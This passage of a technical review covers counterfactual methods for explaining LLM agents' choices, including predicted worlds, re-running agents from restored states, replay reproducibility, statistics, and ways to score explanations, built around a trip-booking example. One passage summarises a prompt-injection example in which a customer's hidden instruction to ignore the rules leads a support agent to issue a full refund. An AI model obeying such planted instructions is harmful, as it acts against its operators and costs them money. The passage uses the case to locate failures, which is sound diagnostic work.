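Five language models explained ten driving scenarios, with up to three questions about each. For comparison, each model also answered from the initial description alone. Another language model, Claude 3.5, graded the explanations from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the researchers' own. It also used each explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action.

| Model | Correctness, alone → AXIS | Goal predicted, alone → AXIS | Next action predicted, alone → AXIS |
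|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With AXIS, correctness rose for every model and goal prediction rose for four of the five, but next-action prediction fell for three. On average, the judge correctly predicted the goal 66% of the time with AXIS and 56% without any explanation. For the next action, the figures were 57% and 53%, so the explanations hardly helped.

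The study is also small. Its percentages correspond to 22 questions, so GPT-4.1's gain in goal prediction comes from three more right answers. The error ranges of the correctness scores with and without AXIS overlap for GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, touch for DeepSeek-V3, and are separate only for o4-mini. Even o4-mini's gain is about 1.5 times the combined error, and researchers usually look for about twice. The rise in all five scores is better evidence than any single gain, although the same judge graded the same questions each time.

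The way explanations were chosen for reporting also favours AXIS. For each question, the researchers took the round whose explanation scored highest on correctness and user preference together. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the average even if the explanations haven't improved. Suppose an explanation is equally likely to score 2, 3 or 4. One attempt scores 3 on average, while the best of five independent attempts scores about 3.9. The rounds of AXIS build on one another, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the largest gain in the table is only 0.64. Averages for single rounds could also be higher than the average for the model alone, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A user would still get the final explanation, because there would be no expert's explanation to help pick the best round.

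Using a language model as the judge adds further doubt. Claude 3.5 often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may find unnecessary. The researchers suggest that long explanations from the reasoning models confused the judge, which could account for some of the drops in next-action prediction. They acknowledge that the study needs to be repeated with people.

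The language models had trouble with some scenarios, regardless of the judge's assessment. When another vehicle behaved irrationally, they mostly ignored it, and they never asked the simulator to make a vehicle act irrationally. Similarly, an agent that assumes the morning flight will be on time would never simulate a delay. In one round, Llama removed a vehicle it hadn't tested before, then based its explanation on that result and ignored all earlier ones.

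### Turning vague alternatives into something to simulate

Users don't always name a specific action. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, handle vaguer alternatives for a controller that keeps the water in connected tanks at set levels by adjusting two pumps. The controller is a trained neural network, and language models only interpret the questions, write code and explain the results. The system accepts three kinds of foil:

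- an action, such as setting pump 1 to 2.5 volts for a period;
- a style of behaviour, such as being more conservative;
- a different policy, such as a simple controller that switches the pumps between two settings.

For a style, the language model chooses a smoothing factor α, and the program calculates

new voltage = last new voltage + α × (original voltage − last new voltage)

If the voltage was 2, α is 0.3, and the controller jumped to 5 and stayed there, the new voltages are 2.9 and then 3.53. The simulator applies them for the chosen period and then returns control to the original network. For the trip, an agent could likewise turn "why not something safer?" into a three-hour margin before the meeting, and it should tell the user which margin it chose.

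Kim and colleagues tested whether language models recognised what kind of explanation each of 90 questions called for. GPT-4.1 was right 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. GPT-4.1 also filled in every argument correctly, including the smoothing factors. Most of the misclassified questions were about behaviour, such as a request to keep the same action, which would also fit the other two kinds of foil.

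These rates are better than OptiChat's on the why-not questions in the previous section, probably because the model usually only had to choose a ready-made function. Questions about a different policy require new code. The system was tested on ten such questions, seven times each, with up to ten attempts each time. Adding a language model that read the error messages and advised the coder reduced both the attempts and the failures, because without this advice the coder often repeated the same mistake. Another language model judged whether the code did what the user asked, so if both it and the coder misread the question in the same way, the result would count as a success. All the tests used one system of tanks with a good simulator.

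### When a language model predicts the world

Most of what language-model agents do has no simulator. A language model can be used instead, reading the history and the next action and predicting the environment's reply. In the trip example, it would write what the booking site would show after the agent selected the flight.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how often such predictions were exactly right in five text environments. They tested models prompted with only instructions and up to three examples, and small models that they trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually the best of the prompted models, and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two they trained.

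| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop, an online shop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench, calls to software tools | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

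The small trained model beat the much stronger untrained one in all five environments, so experience of the particular environment seems to matter more than general ability. The measure counts a reply with the right content in different words as wrong, but even a more lenient measure of shared words gave Claude only 13.1 out of 100 on the software tools, compared with 79.2 for the trained model. Of the five environments, these tools and the web shop are the most like a booking site, where an untrained model can't know today's fares even if it understands how booking works.

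*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models, reports that even strong models do only modestly well on an older set of text games. They had particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes that the environment made by itself. Both matter for the trip, where the agent has to add up costs and a fare can rise while it compares options.

### How errors add up over ten steps

A predicted run needs a correct reply at every step. If each prediction is independently right with probability p, the chance that k predictions are all right is p^k.

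| Accuracy per step | All right after 3 steps | All right after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 79.05% (trained Qwen, WebShop) | 49.4% | 9.5% |
| 58.8% (Claude without examples, WebShop) | 20.3% | 0.5% |

The independence assumption is rarely true. Errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so the real chance of a flawless run is higher than in the table. For example, if half of all trips are easy and half are hard, and the model correctly predicts every step of the easy trips and 80% of the steps of the hard ones, its average accuracy is 90%. It gets all ten steps right in 55% of trips, rather than the 35% expected under independence.

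The formula also counts only flawless runs, but some errors do more harm than others. If the model gets the colour of a button wrong, the price of the flight is still right, whereas if it wrongly predicts that the flight is sold out, everything after that describes the wrong trip. *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes how small errors multiply when a model uses its own predictions as input. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that error grew exponentially with the number of steps in one model of physical motion and more slowly in the other three. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

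Li and colleagues tested whole runs by letting agents act inside the predicted world and then replaying the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate on replay by the agent's normal success rate. When the trained Qwen model predicted the world, this ratio averaged 0.96 for the household tasks and 0.67 for the web shop. GPT-5 succeeded on 51% of the shopping tasks normally and on 31% when it chose its actions in the predicted shop. Predicted runs are much more useful than one would expect from the 9.5%, but they lose about a third of the successes in the web shop, the environment most like a booking site.

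A high ratio still doesn't guarantee a right answer about any one alternative, because it only compares success rates. The agent may succeed on different tasks in the two worlds, and the ratio doesn't show whether a predicted price was right. The predicted world can also be too optimistic. GPT-4o-mini solved every text adventure in the predicted world, but the same actions solved only 69% of them in the real one. An agent that relied on those predictions would tell the user that every plan works, when about three in ten would fail.

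Predicting the whole sequence at once can limit the accumulation. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, trained a model to read the current state and all the planned actions and list the changes each action causes. A program then applies the changes to the state. For the flight, the list might show that booking lowers the remaining budget by 210, the taxi lowers it by another 45, and the meeting stays at 10:00. The program copies everything else, so the model can't alter it by mistake. At ten steps, this beat the best method that worked directly from the raw history by 12.3% in one environment and 9.3% in another, and cut the error by almost 30% in a third.

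Wang and colleagues also found a problem that matters more for why-not questions. When they changed the future actions, only their own model's predictions changed accordingly to a statistically significant degree. The other models' predictions either showed no clear response or changed in the opposite direction from the real outcomes. Such a model could predict the usual course of a trip quite accurately and still give nearly the same answer for the flight as for the train. Before relying on a predicted foil, the operators should therefore test the model on pairs of alternatives with known outcomes, and check the predicted difference as well as each prediction.

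### Predicting the agent's next choice

The agent's later actions are easier to obtain than the environment's responses, because operators can run the agent on the predicted responses, as Li and colleagues did. But a new run may differ from the original by chance. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, estimate what an agent would do in a changed situation, given what it did in the original one.

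In an example from Pona and colleagues, an agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a jungle with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. A method that works on the output text would make option 2 more likely in the jungle because the agent chose it before. Pona and colleagues instead classify the choice as cautious or courageous, use that to update the probabilities in the new situation, and then translate these back into probabilities for the options. Hiding from the bear therefore makes the two cautious options in the jungle more likely. Similarly, an agent that chose the early train out of caution would probably take a taxi from the airport rather than a slow bus.

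In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, the resulting choices were more consistent in meaning with the originals than those from a text-level method. That consistency doesn't show that the agent would have made those choices. The estimate also depends on choosing the right category. If the agent took the train because it was first in the list, caution is the wrong category and the prediction for the taxi has no basis.

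### Replacing a step and predicting the result

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use prediction to find which step made an agent fail. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The system replaces the original step with each correction in turn and works out whether the rest of the run would then succeed. For Python programming tasks, it runs the code against tests. For web research, a language model judges the modified run, which the paper calls predictive re-execution. The system does the same for school mathematics, although one passage in the appendix describes that as real execution. If at least one correction works, the step counts as responsible for the failure.

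The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. Running the programs confirmed 201 of these, so the other 354 appear to rest on prediction. The researchers checked 30 predicted repairs by hand in each of two web-research benchmarks. In the first, 20 repairs were right, 2 were wrong and 8 were unclear. The reported precision of 90.9% leaves out the unclear cases, and counting them as wrong would give 67%. In the second, 25 were right, 4 were wrong and 1 was unclear. With so few cases, the true precision could be as low as about 70% in either benchmark, even without the unclear cases.

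The instructions for writing the corrections contained the right answer, with a warning not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on the first benchmark and from 64.7% to 58.7% on the second, but it didn't fall on mathematics or programming. A user asking about the flight doesn't know the right answer in advance, so the figures without it are the better guide.

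The procedure is also lenient in counting a step as responsible when any one of three corrections works. If a run has a 20% chance of succeeding on a new attempt whatever happens at that step, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time. The procedure doesn't replay the original step as a control, which would show how often this happens. The agent can make the same error with the trip if it simulates the flight three times and reports only the best result.

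### Agents that imagine alternatives before acting

An agent can also predict the results of alternatives while planning. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a model that proposes a move in a simple game, generates a picture of the result and continues planning from that picture. In one version, it learned to stop at some steps, picture the result of a different move and reject that move if the result looked bad. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets, one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

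The researchers varied how many moves the agent made before it saw the real game again. The figures are for the version that follows a single imagined plan.

| Moves before the next real view | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 84% | 62% | 42% |
| 3 | 53% | 38% | 59% | 24% |
| 5 | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| 10 | 15% | 7% | 21% | 9% |
| No further view | 19% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

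Replacing the inaccurate pictures with true ones in the five-move setting raised success from 37% to 81% in Pacman, but only from 40% to 43% in Sokoban. The ghosts in Pacman move by themselves, while the boxes in Sokoban move only when the player pushes them. The results fit the survey's finding that changes made by the environment are hard to predict. For the trip, the agent's own bookings should be easier to predict than delays, traffic or price changes.

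Picturing and rejecting alternatives helped most in the hardest puzzles. In four-box Sokoban puzzles with one critical decision, success rose from 22% to 32%, although the agent got no real views of the puzzle during the run. Success rose from 34% to 39% with three boxes and fell from 87% to 84% with two. After further training that rewarded only success, the agent pictured alternatives more often at points where a wrong move would make the puzzle unsolvable.

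The rejected branches could serve as the kind of record described earlier. If the agent had predicted that the flight would arrive at 08:50 and rejected it, the program could show the user that branch. But none of these experiments had the agent explain itself. The agent also learned this format from examples in which the alternative was always rejected, so it may have learned to imagine bad alternatives rather than the best ones. Like any other record, the branch would also preserve the agent's mistakes, such as wrongly predicting that the taxi would take two hours.

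## Re-running the agent with the alternative imposed

Operators can find out what the agent would do after taking the flight by having it take the flight, either in the real environment or in a working copy of it. This measures the agent's own outcome under the foil. The procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the state at the branching point. For the trip, this is the moment before the agent bought the train ticket, with nothing booked, the same fares on the booking site and the same conversation in the model's input.
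2. Put the foil in place of the original action. The surrounding program edits the trajectory and also makes the purchase on the booking site, because the agent may react if the two disagree.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end of the task several times, each time from a fresh copy of that state. These continuations are the foil runs.
4. Make the same number of control runs. In these, the program repeats the train purchase and the agent continues from there.
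5. Compare the two groups of results.

The control runs are necessary because the original trip is only one result. The agent may have been lucky after it bought the train ticket, and restoring the state may have changed something. The control runs start from the same restored state as the foil runs and also vary by chance, so a consistent difference between the groups comes from the flight.

### Getting back to the branching point

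Operators can save a copy of the environment's files and data (a snapshot) and load it later. They can also start with a fresh environment and repeat the agent's recorded actions up to the branching point. Both methods can leave differences that nobody notices.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots on a benchmark of small tool-using tasks in which tool calls fail at random. A fixed program, not a language model, made the calls and retried those that failed. The researchers loaded snapshots taken at 24 points and compared each continuation with the original run's. Every loaded snapshot was identical to the saved one, but many of the runs continued differently from the original.

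| State restored from | Runs that differed when 5% of calls fail | Runs that differed when 20% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot plus the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Recorded actions, repeated from the start | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The differences came from the random numbers that decided which calls failed. A program takes these numbers in order from a sequence, and a starting value called the seed determines the whole sequence. The snapshot didn't record how much of the sequence the original run had already used, so the restored run drew its numbers from a different place in it, and different calls failed. The runs differed about as often as they would have with unrelated random numbers.

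Comparing restored runs with each other would have missed the problem. The researchers loaded each snapshot five times, and the five copies always behaved identically because they all started from the same wrong position. A restored run therefore has to match the original run, or one rebuilt from the recorded actions.

Identical copies cause a second problem for a why-not question. The agent's own choice could have led to a range of results, but five runs with the same random numbers in the environment show only one way the environment could have behaved. Operators can use exact replay to check that they have restored the state correctly. After that, they should let the random numbers vary between continuations.

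The final grade was the same in every comparison, probably because the program kept retrying until a call succeeded. A language model may not always retry. If a flight search fails once, the agent might search again on one run and book a coach on another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences change what a language model does.

They found another fault in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they restored the saved database files, the software kept using the version it held in memory and gave no error message. In the trip example, this would leave the train ticket in the user's account while the agent bought the flight.

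Repeating the recorded actions avoids some of these faults, but the same actions can lead to different states in an environment with any randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise one study on these grounds, because it checked only that both groups of runs had repeated the same commands. None of the earlier studies they reviewed reported how often restored runs matched the original.

### After the runs separate

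Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, does report a measurement of this kind, for the case where a different language model takes over partway through a task. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software. For each task, Gonuguntla ran the agent to the end and then went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through. A program started a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and repeated the recorded commands up to that point. Then either a different model or, as a control, the original model continued with the same conversation.

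The program repeated 11,702 commands across 708 branches, and all but one gave the same return code as before, a number that shows whether a command succeeded. This is good evidence for software tasks, but the same check would be weak for a booking site, because a fare search succeeds whether the fare is 210 or 260.

The runs diverged soon after that point, including many of the controls. The figures below are for the earlier branching point. Edit distance measures how much the commands changed, from 0 for identical commands to 1 for completely different ones. The last column shows how much of the original recording still applied, up to the first command that differed.

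| Started by | Continued by | Runs that differed | Edit distance | Recording still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Smaller model (control) | 95.5% | 0.67 | 27.3% |
| Smaller model | Larger model | 100% | 0.94 | 3.2% |
| Larger model | Larger model (control) | 53.3% | 0.23 | 73.8% |
| Larger model | Smaller model | 97.8% | 0.90 | 8.0% |

The two changes of model produced edit distances of 0.94 and 0.90, so without the controls both would appear to rewrite almost everything. But the smaller model's commands differed by 0.67 even when nothing had changed, so the new model accounts for only 0.27 of the first distance, compared with 0.66 of the second. In theory the controls should have been identical to the original runs, because both models ran at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word. The two models also ran in different compressed formats,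 so the difference between them may come from the format rather than their size.

The table also shows why operators can't save money by reusing recorded observations. After an early change of model, at most 8% of the recording was still valid. In the trip example, the recording contains what the site displayed after the agent bought the train ticket. If the agent buys the flight instead, it needs a taxi fare, which it may never have looked up.

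Gonuguntla tested a related shortcut, predicting the result of switching models from the new model's own recorded run on the same task. For the trip, this would be like finding an old run in which the agent flew and reporting how it ended. The predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. Five cases involved an actual or predicted success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a method can score well overall and still make the errors a user would care about.

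The models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own, which also limits what the controls can show about results. None of the 359 control runs turned a success into a failure or the reverse, but with so few successes there was little to change, and the results of an agent that usually succeeds could vary more.

The runs can diverge just as quickly on the web. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, choose from a list of the actions available on each page of live websites. They then removed its chosen action from the list and ran it again. In 38% of cases, the model invented an action that wasn't on the list. One step later, it chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs. Of the words that appeared on either run's page, 52% appeared on both.

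The study has no control runs, so something other than the deleted action may have caused part of this separation. Gonuguntla's smaller model usually departed from its own earlier run even when nothing had changed, and live websites can change between visits. Deleting an action, like removing the train-booking tool, doesn't impose a foil, and here the agent often tried to use something that didn't exist.

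### Repeating the original action or choosing again

Gonuguntla's controls differ from those in the five steps above. They let the model choose again at the branching point, whereas the program in step 4 repeats the train purchase. Choosing again makes sense when the foil is a different model, because the question is what each model would do from there. When the foil is an action, it blurs the comparison. Suppose the agent completes the trip correctly in 90% of runs after buying the train ticket and 60% after buying the flight. If it chooses again and takes the flight in three runs out of ten, the controls succeed in

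0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

of runs. The flight then appears to lower the success rate by 21 points, when the true difference is 30.

Letting the agent choose again does show how firmly it preferred the train. If it takes the flight in five runs out of ten, the choice was close to a coin toss, and an explanation that gives a decisive reason for the train is probably wrong.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method that uses this second kind of run to find the step that caused a failure. In the main example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The harm happens at the refund call, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

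An operator can change a run at a chosen step in five ways: have the agent choose again, force a particular action, replace an observation, edit the conversation, or switch the model from that step on. The earlier steps stay the same, and the agent then runs from the change to the end several times. Shah's program reports the share of runs that end badly and how much that share differs from the original, with an interval for each.

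To find the responsible step, the program has the agent choose again at each step in turn. Because the agent then also makes new choices at every later step, an early step that had nothing to do with the refund can seem important only because the agent later reconsidered the refund itself. In the trip example, looking up the weather could appear to affect whether the agent flies, because every run that starts there includes a new choice between the train and the flight. Shah's rule is therefore to pick the last step at which choosing again still changes the result by more than chance would explain, after which the agent is committed.

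Shah tested the method only on two artificial problems with known answers. In the first, the middle one of three steps decided the result, and the method identified it. In the second, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong. A separate calculation that divides the blame among steps gave those two 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The total was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91. In both tests, the program chose again at some steps and kept the original action at others. Neither test imposed an alternative that a user had named, as a why-not question requires, and neither involved a language model working on a real task. Shah recommends reporting how often a replayed agent repeats its original actions, but as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, the paper gives no such figure.

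### The comparison for the trip

Suppose the operators have a copy of the booking site where purchases cost nothing. They restore the state from just before the train purchase and make ten control runs and ten foil runs. A program then checks the final bookings and counts a run as correct if the user reaches the meeting on time, the trip stays within the budget, and the agent has booked nothing unnecessary. Shah also prefers fixed rules like these to a language-model judge.

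| | Correct runs | Result of a correct run | Other runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (train) | 9 of 10 | Train and hotel, score 300 | One books the hotel for two nights, score 480 | 318 |
| Foil (flight) | 6 of 10 | Flight and taxi, score 305 | Four add a needless hotel, score 485 | 377 |

The agent is correct 30 points less often after taking the flight. With so few runs, chance could explain much of this. The usual approximate 95% interval for the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with n runs in each group, is

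(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the trip this gives 0.30 ± 0.36, or about −6 to 66 points. The data are therefore compatible with the flight slightly raising the agent's success rate, making no difference, or causing a very large drop. The formula is rough for ten runs, but a method better suited to small samples gives about −8 to 60, which leads to the same conclusion.

If the operators make 40 runs of each kind and get 36 and 24 correct, the difference is still 30 points, but the interval narrows to about 12 to 48. They can now tell the user that this agent handles the flight less reliably than the train, although they don't know whether the gap is small or large. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the width of the interval. The operators should fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the interval excludes zero will too often lead them to find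 a difference that isn't there.

The best plan with the flight is only 5 worse than the best plan with the train, but with this agent the flight scores 59 worse on average, because the agent books a needless hotel that adds 180 in four runs out of ten. The controls matter here too. Without them, the operators would have compared the foil runs with the original trip, which scored 300, and reported a loss of 77. That figure includes mistakes that the agent also makes after taking the train.

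Pairing the runs can narrow the interval without adding more runs. The operators give the control run and the foil run in each pair the same simulated traffic and site failures. Suppose that in the 40 pairs both runs are correct 24 times, only the control is correct 12 times, and both are wrong 4 times. The difference is 1 for 12 pairs and 0 for the other 28, so the average is still 0.30, but the interval is now about 16 to 44 points instead of 12 to 48. Pairing helps only if the shared conditions affect both runs in the same way. It also doesn't control the model's own randomness well. Shah points out that using the same random numbers for two runs is difficult once the conversations have diverged, because the same number then selects among different words.

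Forty runs of one trip show little about how the agent handles other trips. Operators who want to know how it handles flights in general can pool results from many trips. They should compare the two groups within each trip and treat the trip, not the single run, as the unit of analysis, as Gonuguntla did with software tasks.

### What the extra runs cost

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many steps remain after the branching point. If the agent arranges the trip in 20 steps and buys the train ticket at step 8, each continuation has 12 steps. Eighty continuations then need 960 steps, 48 times as many as the original run. Repeating the first eight steps requires tool calls but no new output from the model, so it usually takes less computation than the continuations.

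Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. If the agent is correct 90% of the time with the train and 80% with the flight, the interval excludes zero only at about 96 runs of each kind. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have planned but not run a larger experiment, with 288 restored states and three continuations for each version of the agent's history. They estimate that it could reliably detect a difference of 8 to 10 points. Their smaller planned tests, with 36 to 48 states, could detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

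Running one continuation of each kind takes much less compute but gives little evidence about any one question. If control runs succeed 90% of the time and foil runs 60%, one run of each would give the same result 58% of the time. The flight would appear worse 36% of the time and better 6% of the time.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs only one continuation for each alternative, but uses the results to train a model. During training on software tasks, the method picks up to four decisions in a run, restores the state before each one, has the model choose a different action and continues to the end. The difference between the original result and the new one becomes the reward for the original decision. Each comparison is noisy, but the noise partly cancels out over the 24,000 training runs. The trained agent solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared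 with 36.7% for an agent given ordinary training for the same time on the same hardware.

Their accounts give a rare view of how much compute re-running takes in practice. The alternative runs took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), more than the model updates and nearly as much as the ordinary runs. In a smaller test, the researchers artificially increased the compute needed for restoring and replaying. The method solved 36.2% of tasks with the normal amount of compute for these steps and 34.8% with twice as much, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. With four times as much, it solved only 33.2% and lost its advantage. An operator answering a user has no such break-even point, but the compute needed will still limit how many runs are practical.

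Li and colleagues also had to exclude tasks that gave different results across three runs, yet 12% of 20,000 alternatives were still invalid from the start. A user's alternative can be invalid too, for example if the flight is already full. Operators should check this before starting 40 runs, or they may measure how the agent recovers from a failed purchase.

### Keeping results for later questions

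Operators can get more use out of each re-run by storing what they find. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) does this for agents that write code, database queries and proofs. After an action fails, the system proposes up to four small changes to it and tests each one from a copy of the original state. For example, if a query for people aged at least 18 uses "age > 18", it leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system tries "age >= 18" and compares the results. If the change helps, the system stores the original action, the corrected one, the evidence and the conditions under which the correction applies (here, that the request uses inclusive wording such as "at least"). On a later task, a small trained model decides whether to show the agent one of these records.

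With gpt-oss-120b, the full system raised average scores by 18.5 points for one agent design and 8.2 for another. The gains were 5.2 and 2.1 points when the researchers stored suggestions without testing them, and 7.1 and 3.4 when they tested alternatives but stored nothing. Untested suggestions are therefore much less useful than tested ones, and this probably applies to why-not answers as well.

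The conditions mattered too. Pu and colleagues made tasks that resembled earlier ones but for which the old correction was wrong, such as a query for people strictly over 18. The stored records made the result worse in 11.8% of cases, and in 34.2% when the researchers removed the conditions. A record of the trip would carry the same risk. If the meeting started at 14:00, the flight would arrive with plenty of time and beat the train with a score of 255, so the stored answer that the flight is worse would be wrong. The record should include the time of the meeting, the fares and the version of the agent.

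*COUNTERMEM* tests only the changed action. Running a corrected database query shows at once whether it returns the right people, so the agent doesn't need to continue. The equivalent test for the flight would check only that the purchase went through. The needless hotel comes several steps later, so the agent would have to continue for the test to reveal it.

### Purchases, changing prices and hosted models

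Software tasks suit this method because a program can rebuild the whole environment from files. A booking site is run by somebody else, and some actions on it are permanent. Running 80 continuations on the real site would mean paying for 40 train tickets and 40 flights, and the agent might also send real emails to the user's colleagues. Shah's demonstrations avoid this by using imitation tools that always give the same replies, and the method does not cover real tools with side effects. Some companies offer a test version of their service, where the agent can make purchases freely as long as the fares and rules are realistic.

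If the site has no test version, the operators can let the agent search the real one and stop each run just before it pays. This shows which flight, taxi and hotel the agent intends to buy. It doesn't show what the agent would do after a purchase, such as cancelling the flight because it now prefers the train. The agent may also behave differently if it can see that its purchases aren't going through.

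Prices may also change between the agent's choice on Monday and the user's question on Thursday, when the flight may cost 290 or be sold out. Alternating control runs with foil runs keeps the comparison fair because both groups face the same prices, but the result then applies only to Thursday's prices and availability. To answer for Monday, the operators need a copy of Monday's fares, including those for flights the agent never looked at. If they use saved pages for some requests and the live site for others, they may combine Monday's train fare with Thursday's flight, which were never available together.

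Most agents also use a model that runs on a provider's computers, and the operators can't fully control its randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four answers they could compare matched the original. Four calls are a small sample, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the provider had used the seed. When they ran a model themselves, it reproduced all 34 calls. Shah gives one general reason for such differences. Providers process many requests together, the size of the group slightly changes how the computer rounds numbers, and a tiny rounding difference can change which word the model chooses. Some current models also don't let users set the temperature.

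Running the model locally doesn't always make its output reproducible. Shah found that a local model reproduced its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, but Gonuguntla also ran models locally, at temperature 0, and one diverged in more than 90% of the control runs. Operators should therefore expect to compare groups of runs rather than single ones, and should check that the controls usually end as the original run did. If the agent originally booked the train and one night in the hotel but does so in only two of ten control runs, something has probably changed since then, such as the fares, the restored state or the provider's version of the model. The foil runs would then involve a different agent or booking site from the one the user is asking about.

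## Scoring answers against what the alternative did

Once someone has solved for a plan that includes the flight, or run the agent with it, they can check any answer about the flight, whichever method produced it. Judging a whole why-not system takes many such checks. Each answer needs more than one mark, because it can be right about whether the flight was possible and wrong about why it wasn't chosen.

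### The four claims in an answer

Suppose the agent replies, "The flight was possible, but it would have been 5 worse, because you would have arrived 50 minutes into your margin." The table compares the four claims in this reply with the solver's result and with the ten re-runs of each kind in the previous section, treating their averages as exact.

| Claim | Best outcome under the foil | Agent's own outcome under the foil |
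|---|---|---|
| The flight was possible | Right: a plan with the flight meets every constraint | Right: six of ten runs were correct |
| It would have been worse | Right: 305 against 300 | Right: 377 against 318 |
| By 5 | Right | Wrong: by 59 |
| Because of the late arrival | Right: without the penalty the flight wins, 255 to 300 | Partly right: without the penalty the flight still loses, 327 to 318 |

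Failed runs can't prove that the flight was impossible. The tester should therefore score claims of impossibility only on foils that a solver has ruled out or that are impossible by design, such as the TREK requests for flights between cities that no airline connects.

To score the claimed amount, the tester can average the distance between the claimed and measured differences. Checking whether each claim falls inside the interval around the measured difference isn't enough, because ten runs of each kind give an interval so wide that almost any claim would pass. The tester also needs to compare the average error with that of a system that gives the same answer every time. If alternatives typically score 20 worse, always answering "20 worse" may come quite close without using the question.

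To test a cause, the tester changes only that cause and solves or runs both plans again. If the agent blames the budget, the tester raises the budget to 1,000. The train still beats the flight by 5, so the claim fails. If the foil is infeasible, a second obstacle may still block it after the first is removed, so the tester instead checks whether the constraints named in the answer are enough by themselves to rule out the flight.

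Claims about the agent's reason need a different experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who says an agent acted because of something in its history should restore the state, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. If the agent says it passed over the flight because of the 08:00 landing, the tester changes the landing time in the search result to 07:00 and has the agent choose again several times, with and without the edit. They also list neutral text of the same length as a possible edit, which helps show whether the agent responds to the landing time or to any change at all.

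Some answers may be too vague to score, so the tester can require the agent to fill in the four claims separately, alongside its free-text answer, and count a blank as wrong.

Some what-if questions can't be checked this way. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) has 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if people had never widely adopted smartphones, and evaluates whether an answer respects the premise and covers the mechanisms involved. Researchers can't rerun history, but they can often run an agent's alternative plan, so there is less excuse for scoring plausibility or, as the AXIS study did, having a language model grade the explanations.

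### Choosing the foils

The best foils come from questions users have asked, because randomly generated ones are often alternatives that nobody would consider. The tester should fix the list before seeing any answers, and the system under test shouldn't choose its own foils. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) shows the risk with an agent playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players submit their orders at the same time. The agent used a language model to predict the results of up to ten candidate orders and picked the one with the best prediction. When the model had to guess the other players' orders, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates but the real gain hardly did, because the model overrated whichever order the agent picked.

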